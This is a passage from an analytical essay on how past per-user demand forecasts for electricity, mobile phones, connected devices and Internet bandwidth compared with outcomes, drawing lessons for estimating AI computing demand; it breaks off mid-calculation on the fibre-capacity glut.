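# How Past Forecasts Based on Use per User Fared, and What They Say About AI Computing Demand

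## How a per-user demand forecast is built and scored

A per-user demand forecast estimates future demand for a service by multiplying the number of people who will use it by the average amount each will use. The forecaster then usually converts the result into the equipment needed to meet that demand, such as power stations for electricity, cables and radio spectrum for data, or disks for storage. Utilities and telecommunications companies have planned this way for decades, and people now use the same method to argue about how many data centres and specialised chips artificial intelligence will need. Such equipment takes years to build and is hard to put to other uses, so a forecast that is too low leads to shortages, and one that is too high leaves somebody paying for idle equipment. Enough time has passed to compare forecasts with outcomes for electricity, Internet traffic, mobile data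 and storage, but mostly not for AI.

### The formula and its terms

In its general form the calculation is:

*capacity needed = adoption × use per user × resource per unit of use ÷ planned utilisation*

A per-user demand forecast multiplies adoption, use per user and resource per unit of use. For example, the United Nations Environment Programme, or UNEP (1997), estimated the electricity demand from television in a community of 100 homes in a manual for electricity planners. Adoption is the number of users at a given date, which is 80 here because 80% of homes own a set. Use per user is the average amount each user consumes in a period, here two hours of viewing a day. Resource per unit of use is the physical input needed for one unit, here the 200 watts a set draws while it is on. Multiplying the three terms gives 11,680 kilowatt-hours over a year.

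Planned utilisation is the share of capacity that the planner expects to be in use on average. The community's 11,680 kilowatt-hours a year average 1.33 kilowatts over 8,760 hours, enough to run six sets. But people watch television in the evening. If 60 sets are on at the busiest moment, the community needs 12 kilowatts of capacity, and utilisation is 1.33 ÷ 12, or 11%. Electricity planners call this ratio of average to peak demand the load factor. It matters to them because, as UNEP noted, peak demand normally determines how much a utility must spend on new plant.

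Peak rates are easy to misuse in a per-user forecast. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) estimated that there would be up to 1.47 billion AI users on mobile phones and multiplied that number by 60 requests a second, its assumed peak rate for one user. Demand would reach the resulting 88 billion requests a second only if every phone peaked at once. If each phone ran at that rate for one minute a day, at times spread evenly around the clock, the load would be about 61 million requests a second, or 1/1,440 as much.

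The formula takes a different shape in each industry, though the terms correspond.

| Service | Adoption | Use per user | Resource per unit of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity | households × share owning an appliance | hours of use a year | kilowatts per appliance |
| Internet traffic | subscribers | minutes online | kilobytes per minute |
| Mobile data | devices | gigabytes per device a month | network capacity per gigabyte |
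| Cloud storage | accounts | gigabytes stored per account | disk space per stored gigabyte, with copies |
| AI | users | tokens a day | chip time per token |

Forecasters often merge two terms of the forecast into one. An electricity planner, for example, may work with kilowatt-hours per appliance, which combines how long people run a machine with how much power it draws. This is convenient, but the planner then can't tell a more efficient refrigerator from one that is used less. The network equipment maker Cisco (2016) kept the terms separate in its Internet traffic forecasts and checked the result against operators' own figures.

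In the AI row, a token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, that language models read and write. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, supplies values for each term. There are about 30 million software engineers in the world, and in one survey 47% of developers used AI daily. If each of those daily users consumed a million output tokens a day, roughly the rate that Epoch AI inferred for Meta's staff, the total would be 14 trillion tokens a day. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips produces about 400,000 tokens a second on fairly short requests, which is 0.18 milliseconds of one chip's time per token. Meeting the demand would therefore take about 29,000 chips running at full capacity, or twice as many at 50% utilisation. Chip time per token also depends on how people use the models, and is about 40 times greater for requests with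 very long inputs.

Use per user is often calculated by dividing total use by the number of users. *A Techno-Economic Framework for Cost Modeling and Revenue Opportunities* (2026) divided the 2.5 to 3 billion prompts that ChatGPT handles daily by 190.6 million daily users to get 14.4 requests each. At about 969 tokens a request, that is 14,000 tokens per person per day, a tiny fraction of the engineers' figure. If the user count is wrong, the average is wrong in the opposite direction, so multiplying the two still gives the right total for the present. But a forecast that multiplies 14.4 by a future number of users can go wrong, because those users may not resemble the present ones.

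### Forecasting the parts or the total

An aggregate trend forecast, unlike a per-user one, ignores users and extends the growth rate of the total. Several of the best-known failures in energy forecasting were of this type, so they are poor evidence against per-user forecasts. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reviews past forecasts of American energy use in 2000. The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo, by Dupree and West, extended past growth at 3.6% a year and predicted 201 exajoules. Actual use was 103. In the 1960s another forecaster, Starr, extended the growth in the share of primary energy going into electricity, which had risen by 2.6% a year for decades. He projected a share of 50% in 2000, on a curve that would pass 100% around 2027. The actual share in 2000 was 33%.

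A forecast that starts from users makes that sort of limit harder to miss, because there are only so many households and they can watch television for only so many hours. Electricity planners call such forecasts end-use or bottom-up models. According to UNEP, they became common because the extrapolations of the early 1970s had gone so badly. They did not replace the older methods. Eckman (2021), in *Training on Integrated Resource Planning for South Carolina Office of Regulatory Staff*, covers load-forecasting methods ranging from simple linear extrapolation to end-use and hybrid models. When utilities use both kinds, the results may differ, and ESIG's *Long-Term Load and DER Forecasting* (2025), from an association of power-system specialists, describes reconciling top-down with bottom-up forecasts as complex.

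Splitting a quantity into parts can make an estimate much better or much worse. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) tested this on 280 people recruited through a university newspaper. Some estimated a quantity directly, while others estimated its components, which the researchers multiplied together. For six very large quantities, splitting typically cut the error about twentyfold. Direct estimates of the number of car accidents in a year were off by a factor of 93, and split estimates by a factor of 1.9. For four smaller quantities, splitting tended to increase the error. Direct estimates of yearly Argentine immigration to the United States were off by a factor of 5, and split estimates by a factor of 47. MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that splitting helps when the total is extreme and uncertain and the parts are easier to estimate than the whole.

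These were almanac questions answered by people with no data, unlike a utility's planners. But the condition that the parts be easier to estimate than the total still applies. National electricity use is well measured and has a long history, so its trend over a few years may be easier to estimate than the habits behind it. Craig and colleagues thought trend forecasts were adequate over short horizons for roughly this reason. A service that barely exists has no trend worth extending, but its future use per user may be just as hard to estimate.

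### How errors combine

Because the terms are multiplied together, their errors multiply too. Suppose a forecaster sets adoption, use per user and resource per unit of use each 1.5 times too high, and assumes utilisation is two-thirds of its actual level. Since the forecast divides by utilisation, that last error also inflates the result by 1.5. The capacity forecast is then 1.5⁴, or about 5, times too high, although no single input looks absurd.

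Four errors of a factor of 1.5 multiply to a factor of about 5.1 if they all push the answer the same way. If the errors are independent, and each is as likely to raise the answer as to lower it, some will offset others and the typical combined error is smaller. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the typical size of a sum of independent errors is the square root of the sum of their squares. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, so four errors give 0.405 × √4 = 0.811, which converts back to a factor of 2.25. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the factor is about 3.6.

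Assuming that the errors are independent is generous, because someone who expects a technology to succeed will probably expect both many users and heavy use, so the errors in those two estimates share a cause. However, the same person might also overestimate efficiency gains, which would lower the total.

Such offsetting can make a total accurate even when its terms are not. *The Accuracy of Past Projections of U.S. Energy Consumption* (O'Neill and Desai, 2003) examined two decades of outlooks from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Total energy use is the product of gross domestic product (GDP) and energy intensity, the energy used per dollar of output. Projections 10 to 13 years ahead missed the total by only about 4% on average. Yet at ten years or more, projected GDP was too high by over 15%, and projected intensity was too low by over 15%. Errors of exactly 15% would nearly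 cancel, because 1.15 times 0.85 is about 0.98. O'Neill and Desai pointed out that correcting only the GDP term would have made the forecast of energy use worse. *An Evaluation of errors in US energy forecasts* found that errors also offset each other when a forecast adds up sectors. The errors for homes, industry, commerce and transport were much larger than the error in their total.

Errors can also cancel over time. A 1963 study by the research institute Resources for the Future predicted American energy use in 1980 about correctly. Craig and colleagues explain that growth ran faster than the study expected until 1970, then slowed sharply after the oil embargo, which the study had not foreseen. The study's projection for 2000 was 141 exajoules, 37% above actual use.

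### Scoring a forecast

The basic score is the forecast ratio, which is the forecast divided by the outcome. A ratio above 1 is an overestimate and a ratio below 1 is an underestimate. Dupree and West's ratio was 1.95. A forecast of double the outcome and a forecast of half are equally wrong, but their ratios, 2 and 0.5, average to 1.25, which wrongly suggests a tendency to overestimate. Their geometric mean is 1, which correctly shows no such tendency but hides the size of both errors. MacGregor and Armstrong inverted every ratio below 1 before averaging, which keeps the size of the errors but loses their direction. A fair account needs both their average and the geometric mean.

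A ratio also means little without its horizon, the time between the forecast and the date it is for. Dupree and West forecast about 28 years ahead, and a ratio of 1.95 over that span amounts to overstating growth by about 2.4 percentage points a year. The same yearly error over five years gives a ratio of only 1.13.

Growth is one source of error and the starting level is another. They combine like this:

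*forecast ratio = (assumed starting level ÷ true starting level) × ((1 + forecast growth) ÷ (1 + actual growth))^years*

If a forecast starts 10% too high and assumes growth of 30% a year when actual growth is 25%, the ratio of forecast to actual demand after five years is 1.10 × 1.04⁵, or 1.34. The error in the starting level stays at 10%, while the error in growth compounds each year.

Errors in level are common because the starting level is itself an estimate. Tessier and Armstrong (2015), in *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change*, give the example of American hotel and motel sales in 1968. The Department of Commerce first put them at $7.3 billion, then $7.6 billion, then $7.1 billion, and finally $6.5 billion. A forecast that started from the first figure and predicted later growth perfectly would still have been more than a tenth too high. After such a revision, comparing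 the old forecast with the new data mixes the forecaster's error with the change in the baseline. Scoring growth separately from level avoids this problem. O'Neill and Desai did so, and also set aside year-to-year fluctuations caused by weather and similar factors. No long-range model tries to predict these fluctuations, which alone accounted for about one percentage point of error.

Scores are harder to interpret when people act on the forecast. In the 1970s the California Energy Commission argued that electricity growth would slow, partly because nearly every home in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning. Its analysis influenced state and then federal law, demand was lower than it would have been, and orders for many power plants disappeared. Craig and colleagues count the forecast as correct, but it helped cause the slowdown it predicted. A warning of shortage that leads people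 to conserve is instead scored as an overestimate of demand.

Official projections have a related difficulty. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) says that the agency's main projections assume current laws will not change. Actual energy use was lower than projected partly because of later efficiency standards. This error matters as much as any other to someone deciding whether to build a power station, since the station stands idle whatever the cause, but it is much weaker evidence of a fault in the model than an error that did not come from a change in law.

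The outlooks since 2005 covered by the retrospective were too high. The earlier outlooks that O'Neill and Desai scored tended to be too low, so a bias in one period does not show that the outlooks always err in that direction. *Understanding Errors in EIA Projections of Energy Demand* found that errors for particular fuels and sectors often kept the same direction over time, so twenty yearly editions are not twenty independent tests.

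The EIA's editions at least form a complete series. Most forecasts are never reviewed, and Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003) complained in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* that forecasters rarely go back over their own work. The forecasts that people remember are also unrepresentative. In a survey of nearly 200 energy experts that Craig and colleagues describe, the studies rated highest for quality tended to be uncontroversial, so they drew less attention than those with startling conclusions. Famous forecasts can therefore show how a particular term went wrong, but the share of them that failed is not an estimate of how often forecasts fail in general.

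## Predicting how many users there will be

Forecasts of how many people will adopt a new product can be wrong by a factor of a hundred. A census can count the population, which changes slowly, but the forecaster has to guess how many of those people will ever want the product.

### 900,000 mobile phones

According to a popular story, McKinsey told AT&T in 1980 that the United States would have only 900,000 mobile phone subscribers in 2000. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility*, which repeats the story, gives the actual number as 109 million. The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of 121, a forecast ratio of 0.008. That error is enormous even for a 20-year forecast, since Dupree and West's energy forecast was off by a factor of 2 over 28 years.

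The story is poorly documented. Sheth and Sisodia, two business professors writing in about 1994, attributed the same number to AT&T's Bell Labs and dated it to "a decade ago", which would be after commercial service had begun. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, an article in the newsletter So What?, attributes the forecast to McKinsey but applies the 900,000 to the whole world. These accounts can't all be right, and without the original report nobody can check what the forecaster assumed about prices or handsets. But if someone at AT&T or McKinsey did forecast 900,000, the forecast was far too low, since the United States alone already had an estimated 20 million subscribers when Sheth and Sisodia wrote.

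The newsletter attributes the low number to bulky handsets and poor batteries, which were real drawbacks in the early 1980s. Phones were also expensive. Sheth and Sisodia put the price of a handheld phone at about $4,000 in the mid-1980s and under $100 at the low end by 1994, when many sellers gave phones away with a contract. Businesses bought 71% of the phones sold in 1988, but by 1994 personal users slightly outnumbered business users. So 900,000 might have been a fair estimate of how many Americans would pay $4,000 for a heavy phone with a short battery life, but it was far too low once phones were small and often free with a contract.

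### Why early data do not fix the ceiling

Adoption of a successful product usually follows an S-shaped curve. The number of users rises slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off at a ceiling when nearly everyone who wants the product has it. The standard version is the logistic curve:

*users after t years = K ÷ (1 + (K/N₀ − 1) × e^(−rt))*

K is the ceiling, N₀ is the number of users at the start, and r is the growth rate when there are very few users. On this curve, the growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − users/K), so the ceiling affects the data only by slowing growth, and it has little effect early on. When adoption has reached 5% of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 5% below r, and a forecaster who doesn't know r exactly will not notice the slowdown.

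Suppose a product starts with a million users. Curve A has a ceiling of 50 million and r = 0.53, while curve B has a ceiling of 500 million and r = 0.50.

| Year | Curve A (millions) | Curve B (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.68 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 2.71 |
| 3 | 4.55 | 4.45 |
| 4 | 7.27 | 7.30 |
| 10 | 40 | 115 |
| 15 | 49 | 392 |
| 20 | 50 | 489 |

The curves stay within 3% of each other for the first four years, a smaller gap than the error in most counts of a new product's users. By year 20 they differ by a factor of almost 10. Fitting the early data more carefully would not help, so the forecaster has to estimate the ceiling from other information, such as the number of households. That works well for a product like air conditioning in the Sacramento valley, which nearly every home already had, but badly for one whose uses are still unclear.

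The formula also keeps the ceiling constant, but a fall in price or a new use can raise it. Percentage growth on a logistic curve can only slow down. Growth in the number of American mobile subscribers slowed to 32% in 1992 but rose to 46% in 1993. Anyone fitting a logistic curve at the end of 1992 would have taken the slowdown as a sign that the ceiling was near. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, similarly blamed a double peak in growth for making many mobile forecasts hopelessly out of date within two years. It added that forecasters struggled to model the change from analogue to digital phones.

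### 50 billion connected devices

Ericsson, a Swedish maker of mobile network equipment, made the opposite error. At a press conference in February 2010, its chief executive, Hans Vestberg, predicted 50 billion connected devices by 2020, according to Converge Digest's *Ericsson's Vestberg* (2010). The number included machines that communicate with other machines. In March, Vestberg called it "our vision" in Fortune's *Ericsson CEO* (2010) and talked about pacemakers and cash registers. Ericsson's April press release, *CEO to shareholders* (2010), also used the word "vision", but others repeated the number as a forecast.

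Ericsson's 2011 white paper, *More than 50 Billion Connected Devices*, explained where the devices might come from. It forecast that by 2020 there would be 3 billion subscribers, who in mature markets would typically have 5 to 10 devices each, along with 1.5 billion vehicles and 3 billion utility meters. Even if every subscriber had 10 devices and every vehicle and meter were connected, the total would be only 34.5 billion. In a set of Ericsson slides, *Preparing for the Connected Devices Explosion*, Vuckovic (2011) assumed about 10 billion connections from phones and mobile broadband and wrote that the remainder "must come from new categories". It looks as if Ericsson chose the total first and then had to find another 40 billion devices to reach it.

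Cisco reached the same total with a different method. Evans (2011), in *The Internet of Things*, put the number of connected devices at 12.5 billion in 2010 and predicted 25 billion in 2015 and 50 billion in 2020. Evans reported starting from 500 million devices in 2003 and doubling that number every 5.32 years, a rate that researchers had measured in Internet routing data rather than in counts of devices. But this gives only 1.2 billion devices in 2010, a tenth of Evans's number, and 4.6 billion in 2020. Doubling every 5.32 years from 12.5 billion does give about 46 billion in 2020, so the stated growth rate roughly fits the forecast, but the starting level is unexplained. That level was also very uncertain, since sixteen months earlier Evans (2009), in *Top 25 Technology Predictions*, had expected 35 billion devices by 2010.

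IoT Analytics' *State of the IoT 2020* (2020) counted 21.7 billion active connected devices that year, which gives a forecast ratio of 2.3. Of these, 11.7 billion were "Internet of things" devices, such as connected cars, meters and home appliances, and the other 10 billion were phones and computers. Ericsson's slides were therefore about right on phones and mobile broadband, though the categories don't match exactly. Almost all of the error was in the new categories, where the forecast required 40 billion devices and there were about 12 billion.

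Other estimates of the number of Internet of things devices in 2020 include 12.6 billion from Ericsson (2020) and 6.6 billion from ABI Research's *Cellular IoT Devices Will Hit a Global Total of 5.7 Billion* (2020). Adding 10 billion phones and computers to each puts the forecast ratio between 2.2 and 3.0.

Both forecasters had lowered their numbers well before then. Ericsson (2015) forecast 26 billion devices for 2020 and presented this as confirmation that the world was "well on the way" to 50 billion, but Total Telecom's headline was *Ericsson in U-turn over 50bn connected devices prediction*. In a blog post from Ericsson (2021), a member of the forecasting team recalled that executives had debated when and how to release the lower number, but never whether to change the data, and had approved it one day before the launch. Evans had lowered the forecast to 30 billion by 2016, though people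 still widely cited the old number (IEEE Spectrum, *Popular Internet of Things Forecast of 50 Billion Devices by 2020*, 2016).

Revised forecasts have not always been more accurate. In 2018 IoT Analytics forecast 21.5 billion Internet-of-things devices for 2025. In 2020, after rapid growth in China and in home devices, it raised that forecast to 30.9 billion. *State of IoT 2025* (IoT Business News, 2025) reports that the firm expected 21.1 billion by the end of 2025, so the 2018 forecast was almost exactly right and the 2020 one was 46% too high. The firm now expects 39 billion in 2030. Another 10 billion phones and computers would bring the total to about the 50 billion Ericsson forecast, roughly ten years late.

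Ericsson did better with products that people were already buying in large numbers. Ericsson (2021) compared its November 2011 and November 2015 forecasts with what happened, and the forecast ratios are below.

| Subscriptions | 2011 forecast for 2016 | 2015 forecast for 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| All mobile | 1.14 | 1.12 |
| Smartphones | 0.70 | 1.02 |
| Laptops and tablets | 3.1 | 1.17 |
| 4G | 0.26 | 0.87 |
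| 5G | none | 0.23 |

The forecasts for smartphones and 4G improved greatly once those products had spread. In 2011, when there were only 9 million 4G subscriptions, Ericsson expected 510 million five years later, but the actual number was 2 billion. It then made an equally large underestimate for 5G, partly because the industry brought forward the 5G standard in 2017. The forecast for laptops and tablets was too high because, as smartphones spread, people used them to connect their other devices to the network instead of buying separate subscriptions.

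### People, subscriptions and devices

The number of subscriptions to a service can be higher or lower than the number of people who use it. In 2021 Ericsson estimated that there were 8.1 billion mobile subscriptions but only 6 billion subscribers, since many people have a second SIM card or a subscription they no longer use. Fixed broadband, by contrast, has at least three users per connection. Multiplying average use per person by the number of subscriptions would therefore overstate total mobile use by 35%, while multiplying it by the number of connections would understate total broadband use by at least two-thirds.

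A forecaster can count either subscriptions or people, as long as the number of users and the use per user are based on the same unit. Ericsson overestimated mobile subscriptions because of uncertainty about second SIM cards and unused subscriptions, but noted that this uncertainty had less effect on its estimates of actual users or traffic. Forecasters can similarly confuse web sites with servers, or people with the AI agents that work for them.

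Devices are harder to count than subscriptions. Research firms add up yearly sales and subtract an estimate of the devices owners have replaced or thrown away, according to IEEE Spectrum. They often don't know whether a device ever went online. Bill Morelli of the research firm IHS Markit estimated that 90% of communications devices were switched on but that perhaps only 50% of cars and accessories were ever connected. Firms also disagree about which devices to include. For 2016, Gartner estimated 6.4 billion devices, excluding phones, tablets and computers, while IHS Markit estimated 17.6 billion, including them.

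The choice of unit mattered especially to mobile operators. *Ericsson slashes cellular IoT device forecast by 20 billion*, a blog post by the consultant Hunn, describes how Ericsson cut its forecast of Internet-of-things devices on mobile networks in 2020 from about 20 billion to just over 1 billion. Ericsson still expected most of the devices to exist, but now assumed they would connect over Wi-Fi or other short-range links to a gateway, such as a car, and that only the gateway would use the mobile network. Hunn calculated that each gateway would serve 30 to 50 sensors, which an operator would see as a single connection. Ericsson's count for 2020 was 1.7 billion, so the old forecast was about 12 times too high for anyone planning mobile networks around it.

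### Early and late adopters

The first people to buy a product often have the most use for it. Sheth and Sisodia describe the first mobile customers as heavy business users and later customers as mostly light users, many of whom bought phones for personal reasons. Average revenue per subscriber fell from $197 a month in 1985 to about $70 in 1994. Someone who knew in 1985 that there would be 20 million subscribers, and multiplied by $197, would have predicted monthly revenue of $3.9 billion, which is 2.8 times the actual revenue of about $1.4 billion.

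Revenue is only a rough measure of use, because a fall in prices would also lower it. Sheth and Sisodia thought prices had stayed fairly stable, with two operators in each market charging much the same, so lighter use probably explains a good part of the drop. But some operators had begun to include discounted calling time in the monthly fee, so minutes may have fallen less than revenue did.

Use can be very unequal even in an established market. Ericsson found in 2015 that 10% of subscribers in advanced mobile markets generated 55% of data traffic, so they used 5.5 times the overall average, while the rest averaged half of it. If the first tenth of customers were also the heaviest users, a forecast based on their use would be 5.5 times too high. Ericsson's data don't show that they were, so 5.5 is an upper limit on the effect in such a market.

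India is strong evidence against assuming that late adopters use less. In 2017 a new Indian operator began selling 4G service very cheaply and attracted a huge number of new smartphone users, who used a great deal of data. By 2020 the average smartphone in Ericsson's India region used 15.7 gigabytes a month, compared with 11.8 in North America and 11.3 in Western Europe. Ericsson had predicted in 2015 that North America and Europe would still have the highest use per smartphone in 2020. Part of the gap may be due to wider access to home broadband in those regions, because data that a phone receives over Wi-Fi does not count as mobile traffic. Even so, a planner who assumed that India's new users would need little mobile capacity would have built far too little.

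The difference probably depends on why people adopted late. Americans who bought a mobile phone in 1994 mostly had less need for one than the executives who bought theirs in 1985. Many Indians, by contrast, had been waiting until they could afford service, and they used a lot of data once they could. But cheap service doesn't reach everyone at once. In sub-Saharan Africa, the average smartphone still used only 2.2 gigabytes a month in 2020.

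## Internet bandwidth: extrapolating a brief burst of growth

In 1995 and 1996 millions of people joined the Internet, as web pages with pictures were replacing plain text. Traffic on the American backbones, the long-distance links between local networks, grew about a hundredfold in two years. Many people in the industry kept treating that pace as normal until 2000 or later, and telecommunications companies laid far more fibre than they could use.

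### Two unusual years

Until the end of 1994, the US National Science Foundation funded the main American internet backbone, NSFNet, and measured its traffic closely. Private carriers then took over, and most kept their numbers secret. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated the later traffic from whatever data they could find. The figures below come from Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*. A terabyte is a thousand gigabytes.

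| December | US backbone traffic (terabytes a month) |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 |
| 1992 | 4.4 |
| 1994 | 16.3 |
| 1996 | 1,500 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 |
| 2002 | 80,000–140,000 |

Traffic grew from 16.3 to 1,500 terabytes in two years, which is 6.5 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. Before and after those two years, it doubled about once a year.

Coffman and Odlyzko, in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), attribute the burst to new home and office users, easy-to-use web browsers and the pictures that browsers made popular. The growth in users could not happen again on the same scale, because about 100 million people were online by the end of 1997 and another hundredfold increase would have required more people than there are on Earth.

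Planners had expected much less growth. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) reports that around 1990 carriers and equipment makers still expected traffic to grow about as fast as telephone calls, roughly 10% a year, and argued that nobody would need wavelength-division multiplexing, which sends separate signals down one fibre in different colours of light. Around 1995 the usual view was that eight colours would be enough for the foreseeable future, but by 2002 a single fibre could carry 80. Some forecasts of data traffic were also far too low because they did not anticipate pictures on web pages and so underestimated use per user.

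The surge surprised network engineers too. Odlyzko asked members of a network operators' mailing list what they remembered, and summarised the replies in *off-topic* (2010). One engineer apparently recalled that engineers at a large provider routinely doubled the marketing department's forecasts before the surge, but that at the peak of the boom the marketers wanted twice the capacity the engineers thought necessary. Odlyzko was still trying to confirm the story.

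Growth slowed in 1997 partly because the network was full. Manufacturers didn't yet have equipment that could handle the traffic, and a carrier could wait almost a year for a new long-distance line. When new capacity arrived in 1997 and 1998, it grew very fast, which made it easier to believe that traffic was still growing explosively.

### How one firm's capacity became everyone's traffic

The claim came from UUNET, a large backbone operator owned by the telephone company WorldCom. Laser Focus World cites an industry report that traced the claim to a WorldCom press release of February 1997. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (Dreazen, 2002), a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the software company Inktomi also published a white paper that year, which quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, and estimated that traffic was doubling every 100 days. At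 that rate, traffic grows about 12.5-fold in a year.

In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* made the claim twice. One passage attributes the estimate to UUNET, but an earlier one states without a source that Internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". AP then attributed the claim to the government. Coffman and Odlyzko found that the white paper used no data from after 1996, so the department was presenting growth from the two unusual years as if it were still going on.

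Others repeated the claim for years. Late in 2000 James Crowe of Level 3, a company building a new fibre network, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that American fibre could not possibly keep up. UUNET's chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, said in September 2000 that Internet usage had doubled every three months for five years. The head of the London Internet Exchange said in March 2000 that its traffic doubled "every hundred days or so". But Odlyzko checked the exchange's own statistics in *Internet traffic growth* and found that traffic took more than 200 days to double.

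People still disagree about what UUNET's executives meant. In another message to the mailing list, Odlyzko wrote that from 1997 to 2001 O'Dell and John Sidgmore, who ran WorldCom's Internet business, were mostly talking about capacity, and only UUNET's. When the engineer Bob Lucky asked Sidgmore about traffic growth at a 1998 conference, Sidgmore answered about capacity, and apparently neither man noticed the difference. Jessica Yu, another member of the list, remembered that O'Dell's claim was about UUNET's traffic over a short period, and thought it unfair to assume he had misled anyone on purpose. Other members remembered O'Dell saying "every nine months", but Odlyzko had never seen a record of that.

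WorldCom also told Dreazen that the number referred to capacity, for which it was not far off. O'Dell's slides from May 2000 show UUNET's domestic network, measured in miles of standard-speed line, growing about sevenfold a year from 1997 to 1999, or doubling every 4.3 months. But O'Dell claimed consistent tenfold annual growth in the talk. Odlyzko projected that rate back to 1994 and got a national network smaller than a single 1.5-megabit line across the country. Engineers at rival companies doubted even the capacity figures, based on the traffic they exchanged with UUNET and the equipment its suppliers delivered. The distinction also doesn't excuse Boyne, who had spoken of Internet usage. By the end of 2000, O'Dell was writing that traffic doubled each year while capacity grew eightfold.

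Many engineers knew by the late 1990s that the claim was false, but they rarely said so in public. One provider, Genuity, feared that if it reported slower growth, people would think it was losing customers. Others didn't want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders, or found the claim useful when asking for money. AT&T's Internet division was telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year. Late in 2000 Odlyzko persuaded its managers that traffic was only about doubling each year, and was surprised that many of them seemed disappointed. AT&T's traffic was growing fourfold, so the lower rate meant that it was gaining market share, but arguing that it was losing share had helped the division get a bigger budget.

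### What the claim implied for each user

In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko tested the claim by calculating how much traffic it implied per person. NSFNet carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Doubling every three months multiplies traffic by 16 each year, or by almost 17 million (16⁶) over six years. Traffic at the end of 2000 would then be about 250 million terabytes a month. Divided among 500 million users, a generous estimate for the whole world, that is 500 gigabytes a month each, or about 1.5 megabits per second around the clock.

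Most users had modems that could receive at most 28 kilobits a second. They were typically online for less than an hour a day and averaged about 5 kilobits a second while connected. Spread over 24 hours, their traffic was at most 0.2 kilobits a second each, so the claim implied that the average user produced at least 7,000 times as much traffic as a typical modem user. The 15 terabytes were American traffic, so it is fairer to divide by the 150 million American users, which gives about 5 megabits a second each.

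Actual backbone traffic at the end of 2000 was 20,000 to 35,000 terabytes a month, so the forecast was 7,000 to 12,500 times too high. By comparison, the forecast of 50 billion connected devices was only 2 or 3 times too high. Most of the error in the traffic forecast came from the four years after the burst. If a forecaster assumes traffic will grow sixteenfold each year and it only doubles, the overestimate grows eightfold each year, and after four years the forecast is about 4,000 times too high.

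The Commerce Department's report contained enough information to suggest that traffic could not keep growing so fast. It put the number of American users at up to 62 million and said that the most common household modem ran at 28.8 kilobits a second. If all those users had run such modems around the clock, they would have downloaded about 580,000 terabytes a month. Starting from roughly 3,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997, traffic that doubled every 100 days would pass that level in about two years. Growth to 150 million users would have delayed this by only four months. Offices had faster lines than homes, so these figures aren't strict upper limits, but office lines could not have kept up with such growth for long either.

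The 100-day claim was a forecast of an aggregate trend, but per-user arithmetic easily refuted it, because no one can exceed their modem's top speed or be online more than 24 hours a day. The inputs could be very rough because the claim was thousands of times too high. Using 500 million users instead of 150 million changes the answer only by a factor of about three.

A per-user estimate could give a reasonable figure for the level of traffic at the time, although the check couldn't show how fast traffic was growing. In 1998 Coffman and Odlyzko multiplied 20 million home accounts by 25 hours online a month and by 5 kilobits a second, which gave about 1,000 terabytes a month. There were more computers in offices than in homes, so they expected total traffic to be at least 2,000 terabytes. Their other estimates, from traffic at public exchange points and from one large carrier's share of the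 market, ranged from 2,500 to 4,000 terabytes.

### Measured growth

The best evidence for yearly doubling comes from networks that published their records. SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, had an expensive link to the United States. From May 1996 to February 2001, traffic on the link grew by 88% a year and its capacity by 165% a year. Traffic therefore rose about 20-fold over the period and capacity about 100-fold, so the share of the link in use fell to a fifth of its earlier level.

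SWITCH's records also show only a brief and fairly small spurt of extra traffic after it tripled the capacity of its very congested link at the end of 1998. This counts against the popular belief that new capacity creates its own demand. "No matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used", the Wall Street analyst Jack Grubman wrote that year, comparing bandwidth to an attic.

JANET, the British academic network, doubled its transatlantic link in May 1998 and then announced that afternoon usage had already passed 80 megabits a second out of 90. That seemed to support Grubman, but Coffman and Odlyzko looked up the daily totals and found that traffic had risen by less than a third. On working days, average utilisation of the busier direction fell from nearly 60% to about a third. The old link had been holding back some traffic, but nowhere near enough to fill the new capacity.

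Estimates of the national growth rate varied. The consulting firm RHK thought traffic was tripling each year. Lawrence Roberts, one of the designers of the Internet's predecessor, the ARPANET, put growth at 2.7-fold a year until 2000 and fourfold in the first half of 2001, according to Caslon. Vint Cerf, another Internet pioneer and by then a WorldCom executive, doubted this and estimated 80 to 100%. Even fourfold growth is less than a third of what doubling every 100 days implies.

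Coffman and Odlyzko also extrapolated total traffic. In 2001 they predicted that it would probably keep doubling each year for the rest of the decade. They had much better data than UUNET's admirers and had seen similar growth at many separate institutions, but growth soon began to slow. One analyst estimated that US traffic grew 85% in 2002, and Cerf expected growth as low as 40% in 2003.

### Five hundred times the potential capacity

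Odlyzko estimated that the miles of long-distance fibre in the United States increased fivefold from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001. The capacity of each fibre increased 100-fold, so total potential capacity rose about 500-fold, while demand rose about fourfold.

Demand here includes telephone calls and the private lines that companies rent for internal use, as well as the Internet. Odlyzko argued that the industry made two mistakes, assuming a wildly high growth rate for the Internet and then applying it to the whole network. At the end of 1997 the Internet made up only 10% of long-distance bandwidth and was growing by 100% a year. Voice made up 45% and was growing by 10%, while private lines and similar services made up the other 45% and were growing by 40%. If those rates had held for four years, total demand would have multiplied by:

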